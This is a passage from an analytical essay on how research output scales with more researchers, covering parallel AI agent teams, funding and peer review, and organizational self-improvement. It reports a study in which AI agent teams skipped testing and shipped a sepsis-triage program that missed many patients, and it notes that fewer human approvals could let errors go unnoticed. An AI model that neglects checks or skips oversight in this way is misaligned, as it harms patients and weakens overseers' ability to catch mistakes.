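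The second, larger project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents that completed the formalization in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a detailed blueprint. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents also found a flaw in one published argument and avoided it by taking a different route.

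A separate effort on the same classification shows how much dependencies between steps can limit the gains from working in parallel. The Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, an AI system that formalized four of the theorems involved. The network behind the last theorem contains 30,298 mathematical statements, and its longest chain of dependencies has 458 layers. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the statements it depends on, even unlimited agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one. Running independent tasks in parallel made the actual system 4.2 times as fast.

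Better tools can loosen even this limit. Lean lets an agent use a theorem whose proof is still missing, as long as someone has stated it exactly, so agents can work on a late step before others have finished the early ones.

Formalizing a proof can be divided among many people because the plan already exists. Andrew Wiles had published his proof of Fermat's theorem in 1995, so everyone knew which steps were needed and that they led to the goal. In new research, the answer to one question often determines what the next question is. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Formalization is close to a best case for dividing up intellectual work, and these projects show that the limit on how far it can be divided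 is already high.

### How results grow with the number of agents

Wang and colleagues come closer to the experiment Trammell proposes. They gave Qwen agents 12 tasks that a computer can score, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips, and let each agent work for 12 hours. The agents worked alone, in one big team that shared a forum, or in separate teams of ten. In every arrangement, only the best solution counted.

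Adding more agents that worked alone soon brought little further gain, and 50 of them achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved. A single team improved at first as it grew, but on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

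expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is approximately √(2 ln N) when N is large. More exactly, it is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Working together in a small team raises μ because the agents learn from each other. A single big team has only one attempt, so its result is just its mean, and the mean fell when the team grew from 64 to 100.

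Copying is one likely reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, which spreads progress quickly but stops them from trying anything else. Limited attention may be another reason, since in teams of 64 and 100 the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts. The result for big teams is uncertain because Wang and colleagues ran each team size only one to five times per task.

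They also tried teams in which one agent assigned all the work and the others could not talk to each other. On all three tasks reported, these teams did worse than agents with no contact at all. Having a manager reduced the number of conversations, but the workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) got better results from much larger teams. Their agents have no manager either. Each announces which part of the job it will do, checks its own work and merges it into a shared version. The agents had to rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours. Averaged over five programs, the share of tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 21% with 8, 27% with 32 and 29% with 128. On the document converter pandoc, it rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024.

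The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A thousand agents can each contribute something to a large program, because it has many parts and every finished part counts. But when only the best solution counts, most of the extra work is wasted.

These scores do not measure λ directly, because the remaining tests get harder as agents pass the easy ones. Comparing how long different teams took to reach the same level works better. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while 8 agents did not reach that level until the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which gives a λ of roughly 0.4. Progress was checked only every half hour, so the true value could be anywhere above 0.25.

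A low λ for AI teams would matter because estimates of r from history depend on the λ of human researchers. If chip engineers had a λ of 0.75, an r of 5 implies a β of 0.15. AI researchers with a λ of 0.4 would then have an r of about 2.7, still enough for an explosion. In a field where people had an r of 1.5, the same change would lower it to 0.8, which is too low for one. One program rebuilt in six hours is weak evidence, though, and crowding is probably worst when a workforce expands suddenly.

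Existing measurements also cannot show whether there is a ceiling. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula relating the performance of AI research agents to the number of agents and the hours worked. The formula matches the results closely, but it assumes that performance approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, even if they have very little time. Trammell rejects this assumption, and a good fit for the team sizes tested does not establish whether it is true.

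### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of a model can start with the same weights and context, and they can read each other's code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to greatly raise the limit on what many researchers can achieve together, but only once, when machines take over research from people.

The same similarity makes copies less useful as independent researchers. Trammell thinks, for example, that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In the formula for the best of N attempts, the gain from repeated attempts is half as large if three-quarters of the variance in their quality comes from strengths and blind spots that all copies share. The best of 100 copies is then about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.5 for the best of 10 fully independent researchers.

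AI research already shows signs of this. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents worked out how to turn a raw language model into a general assistant and matched the version its developer had released. The agents mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe. Dividing agents into groups may help. *AutoScientists* (2026) had three teams improve the training of a small language model, one each for its architecture, its training schedule and the algorithm that adjusts its weights. Their seven improvements were spread over several research directions. Trammell also expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones by training copies differently.

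Identical copies can also neglect work that none of them is responsible for. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less.

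Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each leave an emergency to someone else. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained much less of it. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

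Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety, so their results do not show how much research a team loses this way. But the agents in *Athanor* had a similar weakness. They inspected the form of their training data but rarely checked whether it was correct. If everyone on a research team assumes that someone else has checked the data, the team can build on the same error for a long time.

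## Funding, review and incentives in research institutions

Referees check papers before journals publish them, and panels of scientists review proposals before agencies fund them. This catches errors, but takes time and affects what researchers dare to propose. So part of the slowdown may come from how people run research rather than from harder problems or too few researchers.

Critics mostly blame three mechanisms. Applications, reports and compliance with rules take time away from research. Funders select against risky work, because a project that will probably succeed is easier to defend. And established scientists protect established ideas, either by turning rivals away or by discouraging them from trying. (Crowded attention in large fields also favors famous work, but it comes from the number of papers and would exist under any rules.)

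### Time taken from research

The best figures on researchers' time come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of American research institutions and federal agencies that tries to reduce paperwork. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) covers its survey of people who lead federally funded projects. According to the FDP, 99 of the 119 member institutions outside the government took part, and more than 13,000 researchers, or 26%, answered. The National Academies reported that researchers spent 42.3% of their research time on administrative requirements in both 2006 and 2012. A later presentation by Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU, 2020) gave figures of 44.6% for its own researchers and 46.6% for similar institutions.

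People who resent paperwork may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and few respondents keep exact records of their hours. Some of the paperwork is useful, since writing a proposal makes researchers plan, and ethics boards protect patients. So better rules could probably free less than 42% of research time.

Removing all administration from research time would produce a limited, one-time gain. If administration takes 40% of research time, a scientist with 50 hours a week set aside for research spends only 30 of them doing it. Removing all the administration would raise this to 50, an increase of two thirds.

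Applying for money also delays research. In 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and two colleagues created Fast Grants to fund work on COVID-19. RealKM (2021) reports that the program opened about ten days after its founders thought of it and received 4,000 serious applications within a week, though they had expected a few hundred at most. Fast Grants began paying out within days and made more than 260 grants.

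The founders later surveyed the recipients. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 32% said the money had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The Yale developers of a successful saliva test, for example, could not get timely funding from their own school, despite the university's endowment of over $30 billion. More than 55% of respondents spent over a quarter of their working hours on grant applications.

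This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the founders surveyed people they had paid, about work done in an emergency, with no comparison group of rejected applicants. Still, if 64% is even roughly right, slow funding prevents many projects from starting, as well as delaying others.

### Selection against risky work

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to support three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that the method was feasible, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

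*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009 working paper, final version 2011) tells this story and then tests whether funding rules generally affect risk-taking. It compares NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. The institute funded people instead of projects, usually for five years at first. Its first review was lenient, and researchers the institute dropped kept their funding for two more years.

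The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who depended on other grants. They removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 appointees and 348 prizewinners. Then they gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees and compared how each group's output changed.

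Appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% of the life sciences by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. This makes it less likely that the institute simply picked better scientists, who should have had fewer such failures. The gap in output opened only four or five years after appointment.

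The institute also gave its investigators generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, so money probably explains some of the effect. The study covers only elite scientists, and a national agency might not be able to copy the institute's detailed feedback, which takes up a lot of senior scientists' time.

Longer grants alone may not be enough to encourage researchers to take risks. When economists asked American professors how they would use hypothetical grants of random size and length, longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to take risks. Those without tenure may choose safe projects however long the grant lasts because they could lose their jobs.

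### Protection of established ideas

Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. The study compared 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent papers with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

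After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, which is too small to distinguish reliably from no change. The additional papers by non-collaborators came from people outside the subfield, not from the star's competitors. These papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

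Outsiders apparently stayed away because they preferred not to challenge star scientists, who do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. Outsiders' output did not rise in subfields where many of a star's collaborators had sat on NIH grant panels, so collaborators may have kept outsiders out of some fields afterward. This result covers relatively few subfields and is uncertain.

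This is good evidence that eminent scientists influence the direction of research, but weaker evidence about how they affect its speed. The newcomers' total output did not grow, because they wrote fewer papers in other fields. Science gains from the change only if the new work is more valuable than the work they gave up, and citations measure that value only roughly.

### One-off gains and compounding gains

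Suppose every institution abolished all administration tomorrow, raising research effort by two thirds, and progress at first rose in proportion (a λ of 1). Technology would end up about 16% more advanced than otherwise with the American economy's β of 3.4, and about 13 times as advanced with the chip industry's β of 0.2. In both cases, growth would eventually return to its old rate. American research productivity has fallen by a little over 5% a year, so the reform would make up for about ten years of decline.

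Administration can't explain much of that decline either. If researchers had no paperwork in the 1930s and spend 42% of their time on it now, paperwork has reduced research productivity by a factor of 1.7, while the total decline is a factor of 41. To explain the whole decline, paperwork would have to take up almost 98% of their time. The effect of selecting against risky work has no similar limit, since one rejected project might have opened a whole field, but nobody has measured whether funders have become more cautious since the 1930s.

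Defenders of the present system reply that some of the time and effort it demands makes research more reliable. Review catches errors before publication, and replication, in which other researchers repeat a study, catches some that reviewers miss. Scientists who skipped both would publish faster but build on more false results.

The slowdown also appears under quite different institutions. Boeing and Hünermund found falling research productivity outside the United States. Semiconductor companies largely pay for their own research, yet their research productivity fell 18-fold. Countries copy each other's review systems and career ladders, so the international comparison is less independent than it looks, and companies have management problems of their own. But the decline is just as clear in industries that don't depend on grants, so grant rules can hardly be its main cause.

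Institutions could still speed up growth permanently if they kept improving. After 26 years, reforms that made research 2% more effective every year would have produced a larger gain than abolishing all paperwork, and the gain would keep growing.

### Why science does not repair itself

Agencies seldom test their rules, which is one obstacle to improvement. They could learn much more by assigning applicants at random to different rules. Because the NIH and the Howard Hughes institute had not done this, Azoulay and his coauthors had to construct a comparison group from prizewinners. The National Science Foundation (NSF), another large American funder, used to offer small, fast grants for exploratory work. About one in ten led to transformative results, according to an analysis that the Good Science Project describes, yet NSF program officers used these grants less than they could have. In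 2009 the NSF's director launched two successor programs and urged officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them.

Results also take a long time to judge. Capecchi waited 27 years for his Nobel Prize. If an agency needs ten years to evaluate each reform before starting the next, it can complete five reforms in 50 years. Even if each one made research 10% more effective, the total gain would be 61%, or about 1% a year.

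The people who gain from a rule often help to control it. Agencies choose their reviewers and advisers from scientists who succeeded under the existing rules. These scientists may resist a change without being selfish, because they sincerely believe that a system that recognized their own work is good at recognizing talent.

### AI and the load on review

AI can already draft proposals and reviews, so it might reduce the time researchers spend on them, but so far it also seems to have given reviewers more to read. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people to keep up. Part of the increase in submissions must come from the growth of AI research.

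arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet gone through peer review, chose to limit submissions instead. They had doubled in two years and its moderators could not keep up, according to Gault (2026). The new limit is two a month, as Cutts (2026) notes in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to submit the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in a day. The cap has sharpened a debate about how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output, writes Frances Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*.

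Submissions have not surged in every field. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that by the summer of 2026, 25% to 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing. The number of working papers in economics has grown substantially, but submissions to conferences and journals have risen less.

Handing the reviewing to AI as well is risky for now because current tools are easy to fool (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth cites a comparison with a highway where adding lanes does not help because a tollbooth causes the delay.

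AI may also change what scientists work on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, apparently because researchers used AI where data were plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other.

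These figures do not show that AI made science as a whole narrower. The 4.63% comes from comparing samples of papers that used AI with samples of other papers, and only 0.75% of all the papers used AI. Most of the data also predate modern language models. More ambitious scientists may also have adopted AI first.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reach a more favorable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, which covers over a million papers from 2004 to 2024. They call a paper creative if it is novel and influential, and find that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the most creative tenth. Both results can be true, since individual papers can combine ideas in new ways while many of them concentrate on the same topics.

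Evidence from grant proposals is more worrying because proposals describe work not yet done. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied confidential proposals from two large universities and all public NSF and NIH awards. It compared proposals by the same scientist and found that those with more signs of AI writing were closer to what the agency had recently funded. At the NIH, high rather than low AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher. Among funded projects, it was also associated with about 5% more papers, but not with more of the most-cited papers. The NSF data showed no such advantage.

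Qian and colleagues found that rewriting old abstracts with AI did not by itself make them look more conventional, so the ideas seem to have become more conventional, not just the wording. They do not claim that AI caused the change, but if it did, AI is helping scientists offer cautious panels the conventional ideas they already want.

### Research inside one AI company

Automated researchers inside one company would avoid much of this, because a model has no career to protect and does not need to win a national grant contest. But removing that burden would be a one-off gain. In the invented case where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, two thirds more research effort would make every doubling of technology about 50% faster, so the series that took 5.3 years would take 3.5. If r were below 1, progress would start faster but still slow down over time.

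The company might gain more from testing its own rules for choosing experiments. It could have half its AI researchers use one rule and half use another, then compare the results after a few weeks instead of ten years. Each new rule would probably bring a smaller gain than the last, but the company could go through more rounds of testing in a year than a funding agency does in a century.

A person or a model would still have to decide which experiments get computing power, which is limited for physical reasons too. *AI in Science* assumes in its model, but does not show, that human judgment is indispensable for trade-offs where data are scarce. Even very good AI judges, though, could select against risky work. If they stopped every project with weak early results, they would lose the kind of research that, among Howard Hughes investigators, took four or five years to show its value. A scientist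 whom the NIH rejects can try a foundation, but one company is a single funder, and copies of one model may all reject the same idea. The company could protect against this by reserving some computing power for projects that its judges rate poorly.

Results would need checking, and people may insist on approving important steps. Suppose a project takes 20 days, one of which is for human approval. If AI does the other 19 days' work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.19 days, which is about 17 times as fast. Even if the AI's work took no time, the project would still take a day, so it would be only 20 times as fast. A company could go faster by asking for approval less often, but then people might not notice a serious mistake until later systems had been built on it.

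## Why better organizations do not keep producing better ones

Reforms speed up growth permanently only if new ones keep coming. An organization might keep them coming through organizational self-improvement, which means using its abilities to get better at reform. For example, a weaving mill that cuts its defects has only become better at making cloth, but if it also teaches its managers to trace defects to their causes, it should find the next cause sooner.

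### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), built a laboratory around this idea. In a 1962 report for the US Air Force, he proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, starting with computer programmers. A group of four to six programmers would build tools for their own programming. Since the tools were also programs, each improvement would help the group write the next one. Engelbart called this "bootstrapping". He expected that many small changes in how people worked would add up to impressive new abilities.

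Military agencies funded Engelbart's work from 1963, and his team grew to about 30 people by 1969 (Bardini and Friedewald 2002, *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*). The team invented the computer mouse and built the On-Line System (NLS), in which a person could write, edit, link documents and run programs. In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to a thousand computer professionals, most of whom had never seen anything like it. The staff used NLS for their own work, as he had planned, and their shared archive grew by more than 30,000 entries in five years.

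Engelbart next tried to bring more users to NLS by volunteering to run the information center of the ARPANET, the military-funded network that preceded the internet. People on the network mostly saw the center as a library, and simpler email programs met their other needs. Several of the engineers who had built NLS left for Xerox's new research center in 1970 and 1971. In 1972 Engelbart tried to improve the organization by dividing the staff into discussion groups that met for at least two hours a week. Members complained about unclear goals and about his leadership, and an outside consultant reported a clash of values. The Pentagon's research agency stopped funding the project in 1974, and SRI sold it in 1977.

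Robin Hanson, who had modeled growth as a series of jumps, used Engelbart's laboratory as a test case for runaway improvement in 2008 blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and that keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson thinks Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else, though Engelbart never wanted to take over the world. Engelbart understood what computer tools could do long before most people, and he led a skilled team for years.

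Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argues that this is because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled forward in time to see modern software.

Yudkowsky replied that the tools helped with too little of the work. Cutting and pasting is faster than retyping, but the writer still has to come up with the ideas. If working around the typewriter's limits takes only a tenth as much of the labor of writing as Engelbart thought, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

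Yudkowsky's objection would not apply to an AI system that did the thinking as well as the typing. Such a system would still need the thousands of small insights Hanson describes, but enough copies of it might find them without an outside community.

Engelbart's laboratory is only one case, so it is weak evidence about whether improvements in tools can compound. It lost its money and its best engineers partly because of quarrels and unwilling users, which have little to do with that question. Engelbart had also expected any real gains to be obvious without careful measurement, so it is hard to tell how fast the team was improving before it broke up.

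### How slowly good practice spreads

Organizations are slow to copy each other's insights, so they need more of their own. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India.

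Productivity gaps between plants last, but the leaders do not seem to pull steadily away. In studies that Syverson reviewed in 2011, a plant typically kept 60% to 80% of its productivity advantage from one year to the next. If being well organized made further improvement much easier, that advantage should grow. This is only moderate evidence against a strong self-improvement loop, because measurement errors make advantages look more temporary than they are.

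*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested how much of the difference in productivity between firms comes from management. A consulting company diagnosed problems at plants owned by large textile firms in India. Randomly chosen plants then received months of free help in carrying out the recommendations, such as holding daily quality meetings and defining who was responsible for what. The control plants received only the diagnosis.

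The firms that received the consultants' help raised productivity by 17% in the first year and opened more plants within three years. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of this kind, quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consultants said they would normally have charged around $250,000, which the added profits would have covered in about nine months.

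Bloom and colleagues mainly blame a lack of information for the firms' failure to adopt better management practices earlier. Plants that received only the diagnosis seldom adopted the more complex practices, so firms probably needed to learn how to carry them out as well as what they were. A shortage of managers' time kept the better-managed firms from expanding, so competition had not driven out the badly managed ones.

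*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that about nine years after the experiment, the plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. According to a World Bank blog post by one of the researchers, the loss was about 40% of the original gain. Control plants were also using fewer good practices, so a gap of 19.7 percentage points remained. Firms often said that practices were dropped because a manager had left or the directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study.

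The firms that had received the full help seemed to have become a little better at improving. Seven years after the program ended, they were more likely to be using consultants and had improved in areas it had not covered, such as marketing, according to the Innovation Growth Lab. But looms per employee had risen by only 26.7%. If the first year's 17% gain in productivity had repeated every year, productivity would have quadrupled in nine years.

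### How organizations forget

Aircraft factories offer unusually good records of how organizations learn. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Progress along this learning curve slows by itself, because going from the 1,000th plane to the 2,000th cuts labor by the same percentage as going from the 10th to the 20th.

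Factories can also lose what their workers have learned. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of about 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the labor needed for each plane went up again. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39% of its accumulated experience every year, probably because of layoffs and staff turnover. Experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next.

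If a factory keeps a fraction f of its experience each year, then

experience next year = f × experience this year + planes built this year

At a constant rate of production, experience stops growing when it reaches

planes built per year / (1 − f)

If a factory builds 20 planes a year and keeps 61% of its experience from one year to the next (f = 0.61), it never has more than about 51 planes' worth of experience, even if it has built 1,000, so its labor per plane stops falling.

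A self-improving organization would make new improvements in proportion to those it already had, so its improvements could accumulate without limit. But it would first have to replace what it lost. At Benkard's rate, it would lose almost two-fifths of its knowledge every year. The Indian plants' 40% loss over eight or nine years is only about 6% a year, which would be much easier to replace.

Estimates of forgetting vary widely. A 1990 study of American shipyards in the Second World War found even faster forgetting than Benkard did, while Peter Thompson's later analysis of the same shipbuilding program found much slower forgetting. Some organizations may hardly forget at all. When a car plant studied by Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) added a second shift, the new workers started with defect rates close to those of the first shift. The plant had apparently built much of what it learned into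 its equipment and procedures, so that knowledge did not depend on who was working.

### The capability trap

Bardini and Friedewald report that people at Engelbart's laboratory complained in 1972 of "hurried, short-term, make-shift efforts" that nobody went back to redesign. A colleague wrote the next year that it was hard to do research and serve the network's users on the same system. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT call this kind of problem the capability trap in their 2001 paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

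When a team misses a target, its managers can demand more effort or give people time to improve how they work. More effort raises output immediately. People often find the extra hours by skipping maintenance and training, which does no visible harm at first. Later, machines break down more often and output falls, so managers demand still more effort. Giving people time to improve how they work lowers output at first and raises it later.

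Suppose a team produces 100 units a week. If it spends a fifth of its time on improvement, output drops to 80, then grows by 1% a week. Weekly output returns to 100 after about 23 weeks, and the team makes up all the lost production after about 45. A manager who has to show results every three months would cancel the program while output was still below 100.

Repenning and Sterman compared two improvement programs in one division of an American car company. The first greatly shortened the time needed to make products. The second was meant to improve how engineers designed new products, but it largely failed because engineers with deadlines did not have time to learn the new methods. Managers tended to blame such failures on undisciplined workers, which seemed to justify putting even more pressure on them.

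This evidence comes mostly from case studies and simulations, so it is better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is. The Indian firms' complaint that directors lacked time fits the trap. The trap should also be worse for self-improvement than for ordinary improvement, because teaching a manager to find defects takes longer to show results than fixing one defect.

### Firms without heredity

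Living things do not plan their improvements, yet evolution has accumulated a great many of them. Companies compete too, and some fail, so one might expect selection to make them steadily better even if their managers learn nothing. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that it cannot do much, because companies do not reproduce accurately enough. He starts from Price's equation, a general result in evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

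change in the average of a characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is how many offspring something leaves compared with the average. The covariance is large when those with more of the characteristic leave more offspring. Suppose half of all companies use a certain practice and leave 1.1 successors on average, while the rest leave 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of companies with the practice rises from 50% to 55%.

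But this simple form assumes perfect inheritance. If only 60% of the successors keep the practice and no other company adopts it, the share falls to 33%, even though the practice helps. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A company's character depends largely on its leaders, who, as Yudkowsky notes, cannot be copied. He calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and corporations have had perhaps ten. Bankruptcy removes some bad companies, but he thinks people designed nearly all of the complicated features of good ones.

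A commenter objected that companies copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. Another answered that very few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after decades of advocacy. The Indian experiment supports the second commenter, since practices seldom spread between firms. Still, Yudkowsky's argument only rules out blind selection as a strong force. A company that deliberately studied its own methods could improve without reproducing.

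Franchises are an exception to poor copying. The staff of a new fast-food restaurant probably could not have invented its way of working, but they can follow it with a manual from headquarters. Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple (1995) studied 36 pizza stores that shared a brand but had ten owners, and found that what a store learned for itself spread to stores with the same owner but not to stores with a different one. A new outlet also gets the recipes without the department that develops them, so opening more outlets may not make a chain any better at improving.

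Toyota managed to copy more than a set of instructions to another plant. In 1982 General Motors closed a car plant in Fremont, California, that was notorious for absenteeism. Two years later it reopened with mostly the same workers as NUMMI, a joint venture in which Toyota ran production. Toyota sent many of the team leaders to Japan for training. By the end of 1986, productivity was more than double the old plant's, and absenteeism had fallen from 20–25% to 3–4%, according to Paul Adler's *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993).

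General Motors could study the plant from the inside, yet it took many years to spread the methods to its other factories. An early attempt at its Van Nuys plant in Los Angeles failed because workers and managers resisted it. Visitors could easily copy the cord that lets a worker stop the assembly line, but it was much harder to convince workers that they would get help, not a reprimand, if they pulled it. Firms can pass on even complicated ways of working, but doing so takes a lot of time from people who already know them, and firms are usually short of such people.

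### The ceiling argument

The frictions described so far suggest that organizations improve themselves weakly. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, posted in 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, claims that many organizations are already more intelligent than any person in the ways that matter for their goals. It counts a company's computers as part of the company. It also claims that these organizations work hard to become more intelligent by hiring analysts, buying computers and funding AI research.

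Luke Muehlhauser objected in conversation that organizations are less versatile than a person and are made up of people whose brains have to fit inside their skulls. The post replies that nobody needs a mining company to compose music, and that the company's computers can fill a warehouse. It concludes that existing organizations whose goals are unlike human goals deserve some of the worry people have about future AI.

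In the discussion, one participant accepted that organizations improve themselves all the time but argued that they had reached an upper bound far too low for an explosion. Another replied that there will always be some limit to what anyone has achieved so far. The reply is correct, because the best result to date would look like an upper bound at any time, even if organizations were still improving.

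The first participant then argued, more convincingly, that organizations have always had strong reasons to become more powerful, so if there were an easy way to do it quickly, some would have found it. We should expect a sudden change only if something about organizations changes. He added that becoming entirely digital would be such a change, but that no organization made of people can do it.

The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West found, in data on more than 23,000 public companies, that profit per employee shrinks as companies grow. This is evidence that large organizations are hard to run, partly because communication becomes harder, as it also does in research teams, but it doesn't show that an organization of a given size cannot keep getting better. As one commenter noted, diminishing returns have been common throughout history, including in the centuries when humanity advanced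 most.

### Organizations that can be copied

A team of AI agents is close to the entirely digital organization in that discussion. A company can save the agents' models, instructions, notes and division of work as files. Carl Shulman considered the similar case of computer emulations of human brains. Copies of a saved emulation would start with the same motives and loyalties, so an organization could test some of them thoroughly before trusting the rest. The copies could also agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values diverged.

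This would greatly weaken most of the frictions above. A company that found a better way to organize one team could install it in a thousand others the same day, though rival companies might still keep their methods secret. If a team got worse, the company could restore last week's version, which Lockheed could not do after it laid off experienced workers. It could also test changes on one copy of a team while another did the urgent work. The capability trap would not disappear, since the test copy would use computing power that could serve customers, but the company would not have to stop production to find out whether a new method worked.

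A franchise keeps its development department at headquarters when it opens new outlets, but a company could copy the agents that redesign its teams as easily as the teams themselves. If those agents also redesigned their own group, they would be carrying out Engelbart's plan, and the thinking itself would be among the things they improved.

Exact copying does not produce improvement by itself. If all copies are identical, the covariance in Price's equation is zero and nothing changes. Someone has to propose variations, and good ones might run out, as good ideas do in other research. A method that makes up for one model's weaknesses may also be useless for its successor, so a company that often replaces its models would still lose some of what it had learned about organizing them.

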